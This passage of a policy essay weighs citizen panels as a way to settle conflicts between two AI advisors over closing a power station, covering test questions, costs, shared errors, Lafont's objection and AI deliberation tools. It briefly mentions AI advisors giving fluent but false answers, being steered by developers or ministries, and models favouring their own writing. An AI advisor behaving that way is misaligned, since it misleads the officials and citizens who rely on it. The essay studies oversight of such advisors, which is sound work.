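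**An "unresolved" verdict.** Members could answer yes, no or unresolved. Mazur's experience suggests that "unresolved" would often be correct. To discourage members from choosing it just to avoid a hard decision, the panel would require those who do to say what evidence is missing and what range of risk they consider plausible. Because whoever prefers the status quo could otherwise win by creating doubt, members would also decide what should happen if the question stays open, before they know which way each advisor argues. They might, for example, recommend paying the owner to keep the station on standby for one more winter.

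What happens next winter will be weak evidence of who was right. If the station closes and no blackout follows, someone who gave the two advisors even odds should raise her confidence in B only to 54%, because A also thought a blackout unlikely. Organisers could instead mix in test questions with known answers, such as how much power certain cables delivered during a cold week in another country, with the names and dates removed. In some of these, both advisors should argue for a wrong answer. The events should be recent enough that they weren't in the AI systems' training data.

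A panel that gets eight of ten test questions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. With 80 right out of 100, collected over many panels, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Governments would therefore need to keep records across many disputes. Test questions may also be easier than real ones, since organisers can only use questions that somebody has already answered.

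### What it would cost

Each panel would need about five days, slightly more than the average citizens' jury or CIR panel. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of about £520,000 for 108 members over six weekends, or roughly £400 per member per day. At that rate, four panels would cost about £190,000. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate cost about €5.4 million for 150 members over seven three-day sessions. That is about four times as much per member per day, and at that rate the four panels would cost about €820,000. Neither estimate includes the engineers or the AI systems.

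That isn't much compared with what the decision could cost. If keeping the station on standby costs £40 per kilowatt, the bill for one winter is £32 million. Time is a bigger problem. The officials would have to start by about March to have an answer in June, allowing two or three months to recruit members, agree on the question and prepare the evidence.

### What members could learn about an AI advisor

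Goldman's five sources of evidence about experts apply rather differently to AI systems. The arguments themselves become less informative, because an AI advisor can produce a fluent answer, true or not, to nearly any point. Panel members learn more by checking whether the answer matches a document they can open.

Officials can ask ten more AI systems the same question in a minute, but agreement among them is hard to interpret because the systems share much of their training data and may share its errors. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of leading models of similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions. They point out that these figures also depend on the questions and on what the models have in common, so they don't measure how independent the models are. Agreement from grid engineers who worked separately would be better evidence.

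Benchmark scores and safety evaluations are formal appraisals of AI systems, similar to exam results. A system with excellent marks in mathematics may still know little about undersea cables, and two leading systems will often have similar scores.

An AI advisor has no salary to protect, but its developer and the ministry that pays for it can each shape its advice to suit their own interests. A ministry that wants the station to close could tell its advisor to emphasise cost, or try several systems and present the one that most supports closure. Members can inspect an AI system's written instructions, which nobody can do with a human witness, but they can't see what its training has made it favour.

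An AI advisor's track record could be much easier to judge than a person's. Organisers can give an AI advisor hundreds of past forecasting questions in an afternoon and count its correct answers, or ask it the same question in twenty wordings to see whether its answer changes. The record applies only to the version they tested, though, and developers often replace their systems.

### Objections to the design

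A panel that meets only when two advisors disagree will never review the mistakes they share. Suppose each advisor is right 80% of the time. The second column below applies if their errors are independent, and the third applies if they make the same mistake on one question in ten.

| | Independent errors | A shared mistake on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 71% |
| They disagree | 32% | 18% |
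| Both wrong | 4% | 11% |

When the advisors share mistakes, they disagree less often and look more trustworthy, but the answers they agree on are wrong about 14% of the time instead of 6%. Officials could send a random sample of agreed answers to the engineers, or to a panel, to estimate how often they are wrong. Checks by engineers would be cheaper and would probably catch more errors, because laypeople are unlikely to find an error that neither advisor mentions.

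One advisor may also argue better than the other. Word limits and open sources reduce this advantage without removing it, but it can be measured with the test questions. Suppose panels side with advisor A in 90% of the tests where A is right, and with advisor B in only 50% of the tests where B is right. An official who starts with even odds should then be 64% confident after a verdict for A, and 83% confident after a verdict for B, because panels seldom choose B when it is wrong. This correction requires many tests with the same two advisors, and it assumes the gap is the same on the real question.

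Lay panels are too slow and expensive to settle most disputes between AI advisors. A government that uses AI advisors widely might receive 2,000 conflicting recommendations a year, and most would need an answer within days. At £190,000 per panel, settling them all would cost £380 million. Panels could take perhaps twenty of the most important disputes. Officials would have to handle the rest another way, though they might learn from panels' results on the test questions which kinds of argument mislead people.

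The organisers would also have a great deal of power. They choose the wording, the engineers, the word limits and the test questions, and the Irish disputes over witnesses show how quickly critics will suspect them. If AI systems also select the material, the influence becomes harder to see. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes that in online deliberation a language model may help people express their arguments but mustn't decide which arguments others see, and that citizens should be able to work out for themselves why they were shown each one. The same rule would help here. Organisers can't avoid making these choices, but they could publish them before recruitment starts and let each side object in writing.

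In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that the public shouldn't defer to mini-publics, because people who do so are blindly accepting the decisions of others they can't control. This objection would apply even if the panels were accurate. Supporters often reply that a mini-public is a sample of the people and shows what everyone would think if they were well informed. Lafont answers that the members resemble the public when they arrive, but the process changes their opinions. A citizen who disagrees with the result therefore has no reason to assume that she would have joined the majority rather than the members who voted against it. Lafont does support mini-publics for some purposes, such as challenging a policy that most people accept or warning the public about an issue it has neglected.

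Lafont's case is strong against Tuttle's plan, in which panels would make law. It is weaker against Pamuk's, in which the verdict is advice, and against a panel that answers only a factual question. People already rely on grid operators to forecast blackouts without expecting every citizen to check the calculation. But Lafont could fairly ask why the public should trust 96 laypeople more than the operators.

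People could use a panel's record on test questions to decide how much to trust it. Suppose that panels are right 75% of the time, and an official's own engineers have left her 80% confident that B is right. If the panel sides with A, her confidence in B should fall to about 57%. She has learned from the panel without deferring to it, and she still has to defend her decision to the voters. Lafont's argument applies in full to the separate question of how much risk of blackouts to accept.

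### AI tools inside the panels

Some groups already use AI to help them deliberate, mostly for summarising and drafting. The best-known tool is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the statement with the best predicted rankings, then revises it in response to the members' criticisms.

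People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The study included a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people recruited to resemble the British population. This is promising for writing a report that everyone can sign, but the system looks for statements people will endorse and doesn't check whether they are true. If most members wrongly believed that the cables always run at full capacity, they would rate a statement repeating the mistake highly. The system might also produce a tactful sentence that hides a real disagreement about the forecast. Panels could safely use such a tool to draft their recommendations, but not to decide which advisor is right.

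In *The Empty Chair* (2025), Suyash Fulay and Deb Roy tested an AI tool that transcribes a discussion as it happens and suggests what absent groups might say. Nineteen students used it in an assembly on campus sustainability. Participants and facilitators said it raised points they hadn't considered, but they doubted that it could represent other groups accurately. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests using AI to help people outside an assembly follow its hearings and contribute to its agenda.

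In the power station case, a tool that searches the transcripts for what each advisor said about the cables could save members hours, but it shouldn't run on either advisor's model. Researchers have found that language models tend to rate their own writing more highly than other text, so a summary by A's model might favour A.

### Expert judges and legislators

Officials could instead ask three independent grid engineers to decide between the advisors. Engineers would probably do better on the cables, because they would know cold, still weather can cover several countries at once. They could also finish within days. Jurs goes further and proposes a permanent federal court with scientific expertise for the most technical American lawsuits. Talbott's old objection still applies, especially in a small field, where most qualified engineers may have worked for the grid operator or helped to write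 its forecasts. Legal training alone isn't enough either, as the judges who missed the flaws in the harassment study showed.

Legislators have the authority to decide, and voters can remove them. But many legislators have already taken a position on the power station or represent the town where it stands. Hans and Saks (2018) contrast juries with decision makers who often have prior commitments or face pressure from interest groups. Random selection and a short term protect a lay panel from these influences as they do a jury, although a panel that meets over several weekends is easier to lobby.

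The two expert options and the lay panel could work in sequence. Engineers would try to settle the forecast first, at much lower cost. Lay panels would meet if the engineers disagreed with each other or if the public had good reason to distrust them, and legislators would decide what to do. The lay panels might not add any accuracy, since they would get the disputes that specialists had failed to resolve. Researchers could find out by giving engineers, legislators and laypeople the same AI advisors and test questions, and comparing how often each group chooses the right answer.
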